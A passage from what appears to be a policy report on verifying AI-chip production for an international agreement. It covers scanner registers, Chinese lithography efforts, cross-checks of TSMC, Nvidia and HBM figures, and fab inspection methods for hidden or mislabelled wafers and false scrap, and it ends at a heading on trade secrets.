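Fabs can upgrade their tools without the toolmaker. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs had improved older ASML immersion scanners with parts from the secondary market. These upgrades would not appear in ASML's sales records, so inspectors would have to check a machine's actual speed. Spare parts also let a fab keep its tools running after the supplier stops servicing them, so a company that expects new export restrictions has good reason to stockpile parts.

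#### Used and stored machines

ASML sold 25 used machines in the first nine months of 2026, but that figure excludes old scanners that customers sold to one another or through dealers. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, a line it introduced in the early 1990s, still work, and ASML intends to support them until at least 2035. They are too old to make leading-edge chips, but today's immersion scanners may last just as long. An agreement would need a register that tracked each machine through every sale until it was destroyed.

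A scanner in storage raises the calculated ceiling on output although it prints nothing. Inspectors should still want it listed, with its location, because the owner could install it within months. Chinese buyers may have stored some of the many scanners they bought. In October 2025 ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said the company had seen "a very high cycle in China" for a couple of years, but sales figures can't show how many of those scanners went straight into use.

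### Chinese lithography and toolmakers outside an agreement

Records from ASML cover only ASML's machines. The Japanese company Nikon also sells immersion scanners, and Canon sells machines that stamp circuit patterns onto wafers instead of projecting them with light. Japan could require both companies to report. Machines that a state was developing in secret would be much harder to learn about.

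Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV scanner using parts from older ASML machines bought on the secondary market. The team finished the prototype in early 2025, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

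Turning a prototype into a production machine can take many years. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with the technology did not go on sale until 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know the method works and some of them have worked on it before. They still have to make the light source powerful, the optics accurate and the whole machine reliable enough to run day and night.

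China is closer to making its own DUV scanners. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. The scanner was designed for 28-nanometre chips but might be able to make 7-nanometre ones with repeated exposures. At the end of that year, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, with some flexibility for advanced production lines where Chinese tools weren't available. As chipmakers install more domestic tools, foreign toolmakers' sales records cover less of the equipment in China's fabs.

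More recent evidence suggests that Chinese scanners have not replaced ASML's. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, or roughly €9 billion. Chinese companies would have less reason to spend that much if they could buy comparable machines at home, although some may be buying while they still can.

A Chinese EUV scanner could matter even if it were not commercially competitive, though. One that processed only 10 wafers an hour and worked half the time could make 3,600 exposures a month. At 14 exposures per wafer, that is enough for about 257 wafers a month, and only 200 a year would reach the threshold of 10,000 H100-class chips discussed earlier. A low yield would reduce the number of working dies, but a state that wanted secret chips might accept costs that would ruin a company.

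If China joined as a founding member, as Scher and colleagues propose, its toolmakers could be required to report their machines, just as ASML would be. The Shenzhen prototype shows why that duty should cover research machines and major parts such as light sources and mirrors. A rule that applied only to sales would miss a scanner its builder never sold.

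## Checking declarations against public and commercial data

A cross-check compares a declared figure with a source that the declaring party does not control. If Northlake's manager declares 24,000 wafers and the fab's log also lists 24,000, inspectors learn very little, because the manager also keeps the log. Invoices held by a customer in another country would be much better evidence.

How independent a source is depends on who might be lying. Audited accounts are a fairly good check on a government, because to falsify them it would have to persuade a listed company to deceive its shareholders. They are a weaker check on the company, because it writes them. State-controlled utilities supply the fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, so electricity meter readings there could show that a company is lying, but not that the government is.

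| Source | What it can test | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audited accounts and revenue by process | A foundry's total output on each process | Wafer prices are secret |
| Taiwan's monthly revenue reports | Sudden changes in a company's business | No split by product |
| Customs records | Chips and memory stacks crossing a border | Product codes are broad |
| Toolmakers' sales | The most a fab could make | The ceiling is far above real output |
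| Chip designers' sales | Accelerators sold | Chip prices vary by customer |
| Industry capacity databases | Whether a plant exists, and its rough size | Many entries come from company announcements |
| Analysts' estimates | Almost any figure | Their origins are often unclear |
| Product teardowns | Dies and memory in each accelerator, and who made them | Nothing about quantity |
| Satellite images | Whether a plant exists and when it opened | Nothing about what it makes |
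| Electricity and water use | Whether a plant is running | Much of the use doesn't depend on output |

### Accounts, trade records and teardowns

Company accounts are useful because lying in them is a crime and because they can rule out some claims. Nvidia values its unsold chips at what they cost to make, which Epoch AI estimates at $3,480 for an H200. The 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in stock would therefore appear in Nvidia's accounts at about $2.4 billion. Nvidia had $8.8 billion of finished goods at the end of January 2026, so the report is plausible. A report of 3 million H200s would have been implausible, because they would have cost $10.4 billion to make, more than the value of all Nvidia's finished goods.

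Taiwan requires listed companies to publish their revenue every month. TSMC (2026) announced on 9 January that its revenue for December 2025 was NT$335 billion, 2.5 percent less than in November. Packagers, test companies and server makers report too, so inspectors could follow a surge in AI chips through the industry within weeks. But the figures are too coarse to reveal a small false declaration. If TSMC left 2,000 AI wafers priced at $17,500 each out of its declaration, the $35 million they brought in would be about 0.3 percent of its December revenue.

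Customs records are useful because the exporting and importing governments each keep their own. If South Korea recorded 1.2 million memory stacks leaving for Taiwan and Taiwan recorded 900,000 arriving, one of them would have to explain the difference. But customs codes usually group HBM with other kinds of memory, and a die that TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan doesn't cross a border until it is part of an accelerator.

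Inspectors could also check a foundry's declaration against its suppliers' deliveries. TSMC says in its annual report that it buys blank wafers from five main suppliers, which it does not name. If these companies reported their deliveries, inspectors would have a ceiling on the number of wafers TSMC could have started. This ceiling would be tighter than the one from counting scanners, but still above the number of production wafers, because fabs also use many blank wafers for tests.

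Figures in industry databases depend heavily on definitions. According to Focus Taiwan, the research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 69.9 percent in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry 2.0 Market’s Q2 2025 Revenue Up 19% YoY* (2025) puts it at 38 percent, because Counterpoint counts a much wider market, including packaging and testing companies. Capacity figures can be just as hard to use. TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million wafers in 2025 and shipped 15 million, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). The difference of 2 million is nearly six times the number of wafers that went into AI chips, but much of that unused capacity was probably on old processes that can't make AI chips.

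In a teardown, engineers open a finished product and examine its parts. This can confirm, for example, that an accelerator has two dies and eight memory stacks. Inspectors need these numbers to convert between counts of dies, memory stacks and accelerators. A teardown can also reveal an undeclared supplier. In 2024, according to press reports, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC, which had said it no longer supplied Huawei. The teardown of one chip could show that TSMC dies were reaching Huawei, but not how many.

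### What is visible from outside a fab

Satellite images can reveal a large fab years before it opens. The building is huge and usually stands next to an electrical substation, a water-treatment plant and a plant that makes nitrogen. An analyst who found all of these at an undeclared site would have good reason to ask for an inspection. Later, infrared images of the cooling towers could suggest whether the fab was running.

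None of this gives a wafer count. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise think that methods a state can use without another state's cooperation are good for learning broadly what that other state is doing, such as how much it is investing in computing or power.

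Electricity use is a little more informative, but a fab needs a lot of power even when it makes few wafers. Suppose Northlake draws 100 megawatts, of which 60 run the air handling and cooling regardless of output. If it made 10 percent more wafers, its demand would rise by only 4 megawatts, and a hot summer might add that much to the cooling load. If it switched 2,000 wafers from phone processors to AI dies, its demand would barely change. Water use has the same problem, and a fab that recycles more water can raise output while taking less from the mains.

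### A worked example: TSMC in 2025

TSMC publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each process. In 2025, 3-nanometre wafers accounted for 24 percent and the 5-nanometre family for 36 percent, according to the transcript in AllMind's *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. Wafer revenue was about $106 billion, judging by Epoch AI's figures, while total revenue was $122 billion. Applying the percentages to total revenue would overestimate the number of wafers by about 15 percent.

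Epoch AI lists the resulting revenue for each quarter and a range of likely prices. Adding up the quarters and dividing by the prices gives a range for TSMC's output for the year.

| Process | Revenue | Wafers at the highest price | Wafers at the middle price | Wafers at the lowest price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-nanometre | $25.6 billion | 1,161,000 ($22,000 each) | 1,278,000 ($20,000) | 1,503,000 ($17,000) |
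| 5-nanometre family | $38.0 billion | 1,998,000 ($19,000) | 2,169,000 ($17,500) | 2,372,000 ($16,000) |
| Total | $63.5 billion | 3,159,000 | 3,447,000 | 3,875,000 |

TSMC probably shipped between 3.2 and 3.9 million of these wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 1,185,000 for the 3-nanometre process alone, which is within the range for that process and 7 percent below the middle figure. Epoch AI thinks the difference may arise because it assumed a fixed price, while the real average changes with the mix of customers and versions of the process. Dividing the first quarter's revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer count gives about $22,700 per wafer, more than the highest price in the table.

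Epoch AI uses accelerator sales and unsold stock to estimate how many wafers were made for AI chips. Its estimate for the four big American designers is roughly 345,000 wafers, about a tenth of TSMC's advanced output. That is half the gap between the lowest and highest totals in the table, so TSMC could have made twice as many AI wafers as Epoch AI estimates and its total would still have fallen within the range.

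TSMC's revenue breakdown by product type doesn't solve this. High-performance computing brought in 58 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive, or about $71 billion, but the category also includes chips such as PC and server processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the four designers' total spending on components at $52 billion, most of it on memory. Logic and packaging made up about 29 percent of that, based on shares from a separate Epoch AI analysis, so roughly $15 billion would have gone to TSMC.

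#### Following one customer

A better test is what one customer paid. TSMC reports that its largest customer, "Customer A", spent NT$727 billion in 2025, or about $23.4 billion, more than twice as much as the year before. TSMC doesn't name the customer, but it is probably Nvidia, by far the largest of TSMC's AI customers.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's accelerators used 7.4 percent of the advanced wafers and 58.5 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. That is about 255,000 logic wafers at $17,500 each and 377,000 packaging wafers at no more than $17,000 each. Together they cost about $11 billion, which leaves more than $12 billion.

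If Nvidia had spent all of this on hidden accelerators, it could have doubled its output. But there are much more ordinary explanations. Nvidia also buys gaming chips, server processors and networking chips from TSMC, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover, and it may pay more per wafer than Epoch AI assumes. An inspector with only public data could not tell how much each contributed.

The memory market gives a much tighter limit. Nvidia used about $24.3 billion of the $35 billion of HBM sold in 2025, and the four designers together used about 90 percent of the total. Even if all of the remaining $3.5 billion had gone into Nvidia accelerators, it would have been enough for only about 14 percent more of them. This limit depends on Epoch AI's estimate of the whole HBM market, and each extra $1 billion of supply would raise the limit by about four percentage points. It also does not cover chips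 without HBM.

#### Comparing the result with Nvidia's own count

Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales can be compared with the company's own figures. Along with the 4 million Hoppers mentioned earlier, Jensen Huang reported 6 million Blackwells, also outside China and up to October 2025. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell has two, so his figure amounts to 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI divided revenue by estimated prices and got 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

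The two totals are only 2 percent apart, but if Huang was right, Epoch AI's Blackwell count is 15 percent too low. Counting each Blackwell as 2.3 H100s, Epoch AI's estimate would miss about 7 percent of the computing power. Epoch AI suggests that it may have attributed some Blackwell revenue to Hopper or assumed Blackwell prices that were too high. Either mistake could leave hundreds of thousands of Blackwells uncounted even though the total looked right.

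### When analysts agree

It is tempting to trust a figure more when several analysts publish it. This makes sense only if they got it separately. If *n* analysts each have a typical error of *s*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If five analysts work independently and each is typically off by 20 percent, the average of their estimates is off by about 9 percent. If they mostly rely on the same leak from a supplier, and their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 18 percent. Adding another fifteen analysts with the same correlation would barely reduce that error.

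Sometimes two figures clearly come from the same source. TrendForce put TSMC's 2025 sales at $122.54 billion. TSMC's own revenue was $122.44 billion at the average exchange rate the company reports. TrendForce almost certainly started from TSMC's accounts, so the match is not evidence that the accounts are right.

News coverage can also make a single estimate look like several. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* described a forecast of wafer use, and a 3DTested article has the same title and whole paragraphs of identical text. A search would find both articles, though they report the same forecast. Estimates that agree on one figure can also differ widely on another. The forecast's share for Nvidia is close to the 74 percent implied by Epoch AI's estimates, but its total of 688,000 wafers is twice as high.

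The problem is probably worst for packaging capacity. Epoch AI notes that TSMC doesn't disclose this figure, so it uses year-end estimates from TrendForce and the semiconductor news site SemiWiki. Neither source can count the machines, and if both got their number from the same equipment supplier, their agreement wouldn't be independent confirmation. A company that wanted to mislead inspectors could give one supplier a false number and wait for it to spread.

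Even careful analysts can make an estimate less independent when they correct it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate of H100 and H200 sales above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the estimate ended up almost where it started. That was a reasonable way to make the best estimate, but the close match with Huang's Hopper figure partly results from this adjustment, so it can't be used to confirm the figure.

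A disclosure is a much fairer test of an estimate when it comes after the estimate. In January 2026, Epoch AI scaled up from Amazon's two big campuses, as described earlier, and estimated that the company had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In February, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The error probably came mainly from Epoch AI's assumption that Amazon had far more chips elsewhere, since Epoch AI still thinks the two campuses held about a million.

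Inspectors should ask each analyst where a number came from and count the original sources. The best comparisons use different companies' accounts. TSMC, Nvidia and SK Hynix have different auditors and shareholders, and a false figure from one would have to be consistent with the other two sets of accounts to go unnoticed.

### Why honest figures may not match

#### Time lags

Output and sales from the same year cover different chips. One Epoch AI analysis assumes that logic dies are made 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, instead of the ten weeks given earlier. TSMC's advanced output grew by about half between 2024 and 2025, so moving the window by six weeks changes the yearly total by about 5 percent, or around 170,000 wafers. That is half of the wafers used for AI. Different financial years make the figures even harder to compare, since TSMC's ends in December and Nvidia's in late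 January.

#### Product mix

Revenue can rise while output falls. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC (2026) reported 1.9 percent more revenue in dollars than in the third, but it shipped 3 percent fewer wafers. Average revenue per wafer rose by about 5 percent because 3-nanometre wafers, the most expensive kind, went from 23 to 28 percent of wafer revenue. An inspector who assumed a constant average price would have wrongly concluded that output had grown.

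#### Transfer prices

When one part of a company sells to another, the company chooses the price, within limits set by tax law. If the subsidiary that owns TSMC's Arizona fab reported $1 billion of sales to its parent, it could have sold 50,000 wafers at $20,000 each or about 67,000 at $15,000. TSMC's consolidated accounts leave out such internal sales, so they show what the group earned from customers but not what each country's fabs produced. The same problem applies to Intel, whose fabs mostly supply its own product divisions. Samsung can put its own memory into its own products without any outside customer seeing a price for the memory.

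#### Figures that change because inspectors use them

Companies publish much of this information for investors, and they could stop publishing it or make it less detailed without committing fraud. TSMC already reports a combined figure for all processes of 7 nanometres and below, which was 77 percent of wafer revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. If it published only that, the calculation above would be impossible. It could also charge one price for a wafer and its packaging, so that outsiders couldn't tell how much revenue came from each.

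An agreement could require companies to keep publishing the same categories and to explain any change. Data from before the agreement would be especially valuable, because companies had no reason to adjust it for inspectors. If TSMC's revenue per wafer had tracked its product mix closely for ten years and stopped after the agreement took effect, the change would be worth investigating.

### How large a lie would stand out

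No one appears to have tested these sources against a deliberately false declaration. The thresholds in the table are inferred from how much honest estimates have differed, on the assumption that a party making a false declaration does not also falsify its accounts.

| Place | Declared figure | False figure likely to stand out | Evidence behind the inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | All advanced logic wafers in a year | More than about 10 percent | The range of wafer prices, and the 7 percent gap with SemiAnalysis |
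| Taiwan | AI wafers in a year | More than about 25 percent | A 15 percent error for Blackwell, a much larger one for Trainium2, and the limit from memory |
| South Korea | HBM in a year | More than about 20 percent | Annual market estimates that agree closely but may share an origin, and quarterly ones that don't match demand |
| United States | Output of a single fab | Perhaps a factor of two | No public output by plant, and internal prices |

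For Taiwan, 25 percent of AI wafers would be about 86,000 a year. At Northlake's yield, that is enough for 1.7 million accelerators with two dies each. In the earlier example, Southmere hid enough dies for 63,000 accelerators, which would be far too few to notice.

The South Korean figure is less certain because the two Korean memory makers disclose different amounts of detail. SK Hynix has sometimes told investors what share of its DRAM revenue came from HBM, which was 40 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024. Samsung is harder to check because it makes many other products. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, every $1 billion of hidden HBM would be enough for about 170,000 to 350,000 B300s.

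In the United States, the best public information is about the companies that design AI chips, and most of those chips come from fabs in Taiwan. Nvidia's accounts contain a good deal of information about how many accelerators it sold but very little about how many dies came from the Phoenix fab. To count those dies, inspectors would need the fab's shipping records and the matching receipts in Taiwan.

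Public sources would be much better at exposing an undeclared plant. In all three places, a commercial fab the size of Northlake's Building B would need construction permits, a large power connection and hundreds of machines from listed companies. Local newspapers would probably report on it before production began. But a small packaging line in a rented factory might attract no attention.

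## How production could be hidden and what inspectors could check in a fab

Public records can reveal a large undeclared plant, but they are not detailed enough to show that Northlake left 1,000 AI wafers out of its declaration. At Northlake's usual yield, those wafers would hold 42,000 working dies, enough for about 20,000 accelerators. Inspectors would have to go to the fab to find the undeclared wafers.

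In 2023, Baker divided secret chip production into three cases and matched each with checks, most of them adapted from nuclear arms control. He wanted to show that states had already accepted similar checks elsewhere, not to recommend the whole system.

| Case | Example at Northlake | Checks Baker lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared machines make more than the fab reports | Building A makes 25,000 wafers and declares 24,000 | Instruments on machines or their power supply, purchases of materials, monitoring of goods leaving the site |
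| A declared fab has undeclared machines | A fifth scanner in a hidden room in Building A | Searches for machines, comparison of the building with its plans, purchases, monitoring of goods going in and out |
| The whole fab is undeclared | Building B | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, challenge inspections |

Later reports have mostly added checks. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors sample chips partway through production. Scher and Thiergart add interviews with employees and audits of the fab's inventory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes inspections to confirm that a fab makes only authorised designs.

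### Hidden wafers in a declared fab

The power supplies and pumps for a modern fab's machines are mostly on the floor below the cleanroom, so inspectors could fit meters there without going near a wafer. A meter could show that an etcher ran all night when the log recorded it as idle, but not how many wafers the etcher processed or what was on them.

A counter inside the machine would be more exact, but technicians would have to stop the machine to install it and then check that it still made good chips. The best time to do this would be during scheduled maintenance. Inspectors would also have to seal the counter or point a camera at it, because the fab's engineers work on these machines every day.

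Purchases of materials are a weaker check. Suppose Northlake buys 35,000 blank wafers a quarter, 27,000 for production and 8,000 for tests. If the manager made 1,000 secret AI wafers from the test blanks, the deliveries would still match the declaration. Scher and Thiergart doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They are probably right about blank wafers, since Northlake uses the same ones for phone processors.

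Inspectors would do better to look for the wafers themselves. Northlake has about 27,000 wafers in production at any time, in roughly 1,080 sealed boxes that robots carry along tracks in the ceiling. The 1,000 secret wafers would fill another 40 boxes. Inspectors should choose boxes on the factory floor and look them up in the log, because checking only the boxes listed in the log would miss any that had been left out.

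Baker gives a formula for sample sizes. Leaving out how often inspectors repeat the check, it is:

items to check = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

Here *p* is the chance of finding at least one hidden item, *M* is the number of hidden items and *N* is the total number of items. If 40 of 1,120 boxes were hidden, inspectors would have to check 64 boxes for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one hidden box. They could check each box by scanning the code on the outside.

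The visit would have to be a surprise. Under its newer agreements, the IAEA can inspect declared nuclear sites with two hours' notice, but two hours would be long enough for Northlake's staff to put 40 boxes on a truck, so inspectors would also need to watch the exits.

Watching the exits poses no risk to the wafers. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors at the missile factories described earlier did this from outside the plants. Northlake finishes only about 11 boxes of wafers a day, so scanning every shipment would be manageable. People are harder to check. If the dies are the size of an H100's, all 42,000 from the secret wafers would weigh about 60 kilograms, and workers could carry them out a few at a time. But everyone who leaves the cleanroom must take off a protective suit in a changing room, which would be a good place for a scanner.

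### Contamination, interruption and staff

People shed skin and fibres, and a single particle can ruin a die. An inspector in a cleanroom suit who walks between the machines adds little risk, because maintenance staff do the same every day and the wafers are in sealed boxes. Opening a box is riskier because it exposes 25 wafers, worth nearly $440,000 at the $17,500 per wafer used earlier. Fabs already have machines that take wafers out and measure them, so inspectors could choose the wafers and watch the measurements.

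Baker mainly estimates the cost of inspecting chips in data centers, but he also assumes that an average nuclear power plant loses two days of production a year to inspections. If Northlake lost the same amount of time, it would make about 530 fewer wafers a year, worth roughly $9 million, or half a percent of its output. Its actual loss might be much smaller, because inspectors can scan boxes and watch exits without stopping the machines.

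Staffing the exits could cost more than the visits. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five full-time people. A site with two exits and two inspectors at each would therefore need 20 people, and the thirty or so chip sites listed earlier would need about 600. Monthly visits to the same sites would total about 360 a year, while the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Cameras and automatic scanners could sensibly replace most of the people at the exits.

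### Undeclared machines

A leading-edge scanner is harder to hide than a wafer because it is about the size of a bus and takes months to install. Inspectors could announce a yearly count of scanners weeks ahead without giving Northlake a realistic chance to remove one. They would need to make surprise visits to check for bonders and other small machines. Baker suggests that some inspectors should guard room exits during a search so that staff can't move things from unsearched rooms into searched ones.

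Inspectors would look for hidden rooms by comparing the building with its plans, as they do at enrichment plants. A secret cleanroom would need its own air handling, chemical pipes and power. An inspector who followed the pipes on the floor below would have a good chance of noticing any that led to a blank wall. The first check would take several days, but later ones could concentrate on anything that had changed.

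Wasil and colleagues would also estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area, but faster scanners can raise output without taking up more space.

The list of machines also has to include older immersion scanners, which SMIC and Huawei are acquiring to make advanced chips, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). If a declaration covered only EUV scanners, a fab that made advanced chips with immersion scanners could truthfully report that it had no machines to declare.

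Idle machines are simpler to check. Inspectors could put a numbered seal on a stored scanner and confirm at each visit that the seal was intact. The IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, so this work is routine for inspectors.

### Undeclared fabs

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, argues that secret fabs are not yet a serious threat because a fab for frontier AI chips is too big and complex to build covertly. That could change as the amount of computing power that worries governments falls, because a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. But a hidden data center of the same importance would be smaller still, so hidden data centers would become hard for inspectors to find before hidden fabs did.

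This is convincing for a new building, but less so for an old fab whose owner secretly refits it. Satellite images would show only a fab that was already known, and the extra power use might look like ordinary growth. The best clues would be machine purchases and the movements of skilled people. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They suggest checking that these people are not working on secret projects. That would be intrusive, but a fab that makes advanced chips would have to hire some of them.

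Inspectors would probably also depend on tips from governments. Baker found that the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and that in three of them it learned of the sites mainly from national intelligence agencies.

Once someone has identified a suspicious building, a challenge inspection should quickly establish whether it contains a fab. The owner could remove wafers overnight but would need weeks or months to dismantle hundreds of machines. Inspectors could walk through once and look for scanners without examining any chips.

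Fabs that have supposedly closed need less attention than operating ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that they stay shut. Electricity use is a much better indicator of whether a fab is running than of how much it produces.

### AI dies recorded as another product

A fab can also report the right number of wafers but lie about what is on them. Suppose Northlake declares all 24,000 wafers, but 1,000 of the 18,000 it lists as phone processors hold AI dies. Every box is in the log, and the machine counters match the declared total.

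An inspector who saw one of these wafers could easily recognise it by the grid on its surface, because a wafer has room for about 60 large AI dies but more than 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each. By Baker's formula, inspectors who looked at 41 randomly chosen "phone" wafers would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one with AI dies.

Random checks work less well when few wafers are hidden. If Northlake hid only 50 wafers a quarter, enough for about 8,000 H100-class chips a year, inspectors would have to look at 828 wafers. A camera that photographed every finished wafer would work better. The pictures could be sharp enough to show the grid but too blurry to reveal the circuits.

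A more careful cheater would record the AI dies as server or gaming processors, some of which are nearly as large, so the camera would not help much. Inspectors could ask the fab to register the masks for each product and have the scanners record how many wafers they print with each mask. But large foundries can make their own masks, so a dishonest one could make a second set for the AI chip and register it under another name.

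Inspectors would then have to compare some wafers with the declared designs. Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips midway through production to check for required security features, and inspectors could use the same samples to identify the product. A wafer is easier to examine at that stage because later layers haven't covered the circuits yet. This check is the most intrusive described so far, since the inspector would see another company's design.

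If the dies went to a declared packaging plant, inspectors there would catch this scheme because they could see workers mounting supposed gaming processors beside stacks of HBM. If the dies went to a secret packaging line, only the checks at the fab could reveal them.

### Good dies recorded as scrap

After testing a wafer, the fab has an electronic map of which dies work. A manager could mark some good dies as failed on the map, then sell them. At Northlake, 3,600 such dies would lower the quarter's recorded yield by one percentage point, which could easily pass for normal variation.

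Inspectors could retest a sample of the rejected dies. Northlake would have recorded 111,600 rejects, of which about 3.2 percent would actually be good. A random sample of 71 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one good die, according to Baker's formula.

A single good die would not prove much, though, because an honest fab also rejects some borderline dies that pass a second test. If 2 percent of an honest fab's rejects passed, inspectors who tested 500 rejected dies would expect about 10 to pass there and about 26 at Northlake, which is a fairly clear difference. At five minutes per die, the testing would take one machine about 42 hours.

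If the manager had already taken the good dies away, inspectors would learn nothing by testing what was left. They would have to count the rejects. This can be quite easy, because a wafer is usually stuck to a sheet of film before the saw cuts it. A machine then lifts off the good dies and leaves the bad ones behind. If Northlake kept the sheets and had shipped 42 dies from one of them, that sheet should have 42 gaps and 18 dies still attached. If it had 45 gaps, three dies would be missing.

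Once inspectors have counted the rejects, they could watch the fab destroy them. Baker proposes this for chips at the end of their lives, with surveillance cameras running when no inspectors are present. It would work even better for rejected dies, because inspectors would no longer need to check whether the dies were really defective. If Northlake shipped 248,400 dies and inspectors saw the other 111,600 go into a crusher, nobody could use any of the rejects. The quarter's rejects would weigh only about 160 kilograms, so one visit would be enough.

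The manager could still swap good dies for worthless pieces of silicon before the inspectors arrive, so the inspectors should pick some pieces at random and check that they are real AI dies from the right wafers. Baker also suggests storing old chips until they are obsolete instead of witnessing their destruction. This would suit rejected dies less well, because someone would have to guard them for years.

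Inspectors at a packaging plant could look for the same dies by their permanent numbers. If they found a die that Northlake still listed as scrap, Northlake would have to explain why. This check, like the one for dies recorded as another product, fails if the packaging plant is secret.

Witnessed destruction is therefore the best check for false scrap, and photographs of finished wafers are the best first check for false products.

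### Feasibility ratings and field trials

Scher and Thiergart rated many of these methods in their 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The times are their estimates of how long each method would take to design and put into use.

| Method | Feasibility | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chip production plants | High | Under 1 year |
| Physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs | High | Under 1 year |
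| Chain of custody, in which companies document each transfer and storage of components | Medium | 1 to 3 years |
| Tracking of raw materials and component parts | Medium | 1 to 3 years |
| Intelligence gathering on unregistered plants | High | Under 1 year |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means a method needs some new technology, which a group of fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. Both ratings assume that governments respond with the urgency the United States showed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

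The rating for fab inspections seems reasonable for counting scanners or scanning boxes, since inspectors could do either with existing equipment. The rating is harder to accept for the whole entry, which also covers confirming a fab's capacity and ruling out unauthorised production. To detect a one-percentage-point lie about yield, for example, inspectors would need a reliable figure for how many honestly rejected chips pass a second test.

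There is no known published field trial of these methods in a working fab. Baker tentatively considers his system highly reliable and thinks some combinations of checks could detect at least 90 percent of serious attempts to cheat. He bases these judgements on how well similar methods have worked for nuclear weapons and materials, not on measurements from a fab.

Wasil and colleagues propose testing verification through exercises in which one team thinks of ways to hide a violation and another works out how to detect it. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the verification technology, although their report is about AI chips in use rather than chip production.

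A chipmaker could run a trial inspection without waiting for a treaty. Its managers could leave 40 boxes out of the log, list a few AI wafers as another product and mark some good dies as scrap. A visiting team that didn't know what they had hidden would then have a week to find it all. The company could measure how many wafers the visit delayed or damaged, and the team could retest enough of the dies that were rejected normally to learn how many usually pass.

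## Trade secrets and market-sensitive information

A chipmaker that ran such a trial would show the visiting team things it hides from customers, competitors and investors. A production declaration would contain some of the same information, and the chipmaker could not choose who read it. Baker found that negotiators of nuclear inspections also faced pressure to protect commercial secrets and their countries' industries but still reached agreements. Chipmakers' willingness to accept declarations will depend a lot on which of their secrets inspectors need.

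### Four kinds of sensitive information

| Information | Who could profit from it | What inspectors need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process recipes | Rival chipmakers, toolmakers | Almost nothing |
| Yield | Rival foundries, customers negotiating prices, investors | The exact number of working dies |
| Customers' orders | The customers' competitors, investors, governments planning sanctions | A check that two lists match |
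| Future capacity | Rival chipmakers, suppliers, investors | A range and a date |

A process recipe is the sequence of steps, gases, temperatures and machine settings that turns a blank wafer into working chips. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process to help the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron win orders for its etching machines. According to DigiTimes, Intel dismissed trade-secret claims about a former TSMC executive that November, while Taiwan investigated. Inspectors can count wafers without knowing the recipe. They might need the number of exposures per wafer to interpret a scanner's counter, but analysts already publish estimates of that number.

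Yield is harder to protect. A rival that knew Northlake's yield could work out its cost per die and undercut its prices. But inspectors can't accept a range, because even a range of five percentage points would leave an uncertainty of 315,000 dies a year at Southmere, the larger fictional foundry, enough for about 150,000 accelerators. Leaving yield off the form wouldn't protect it, since anyone who knows the numbers of wafers and working dies can calculate it. Enrichment companies had an easier problem, because their main secret was the centrifuge's design, which inspectors didn't need to know.

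To check customers' orders, inspectors mainly need to compare the foundry's list with the chip designers' lists, and they can do this with code names. Northlake could report 6,000 wafers of "product 17", and the customer could report the same number under the same code. Inspectors would ask for the real name only if the numbers disagreed or chips went missing later.

Competitors care most about future capacity. A memory maker that knew a rival would open a large line in 2028 might cancel its own expansion or hurry to sign up customers first. Inspectors would need this information mostly to plan their visits, so a range such as "10,000 to 20,000 wafers a month from late 2028" would be enough until the tools arrived.

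Some figures are sensitive for only a few weeks. Anyone who could read Northlake's daily mailbox entries would know how its quarter was going before its shareholders did. Inspectors and any officials who see their reports should therefore be barred from trading shares in chip companies.

### What chipmakers withheld in 2021

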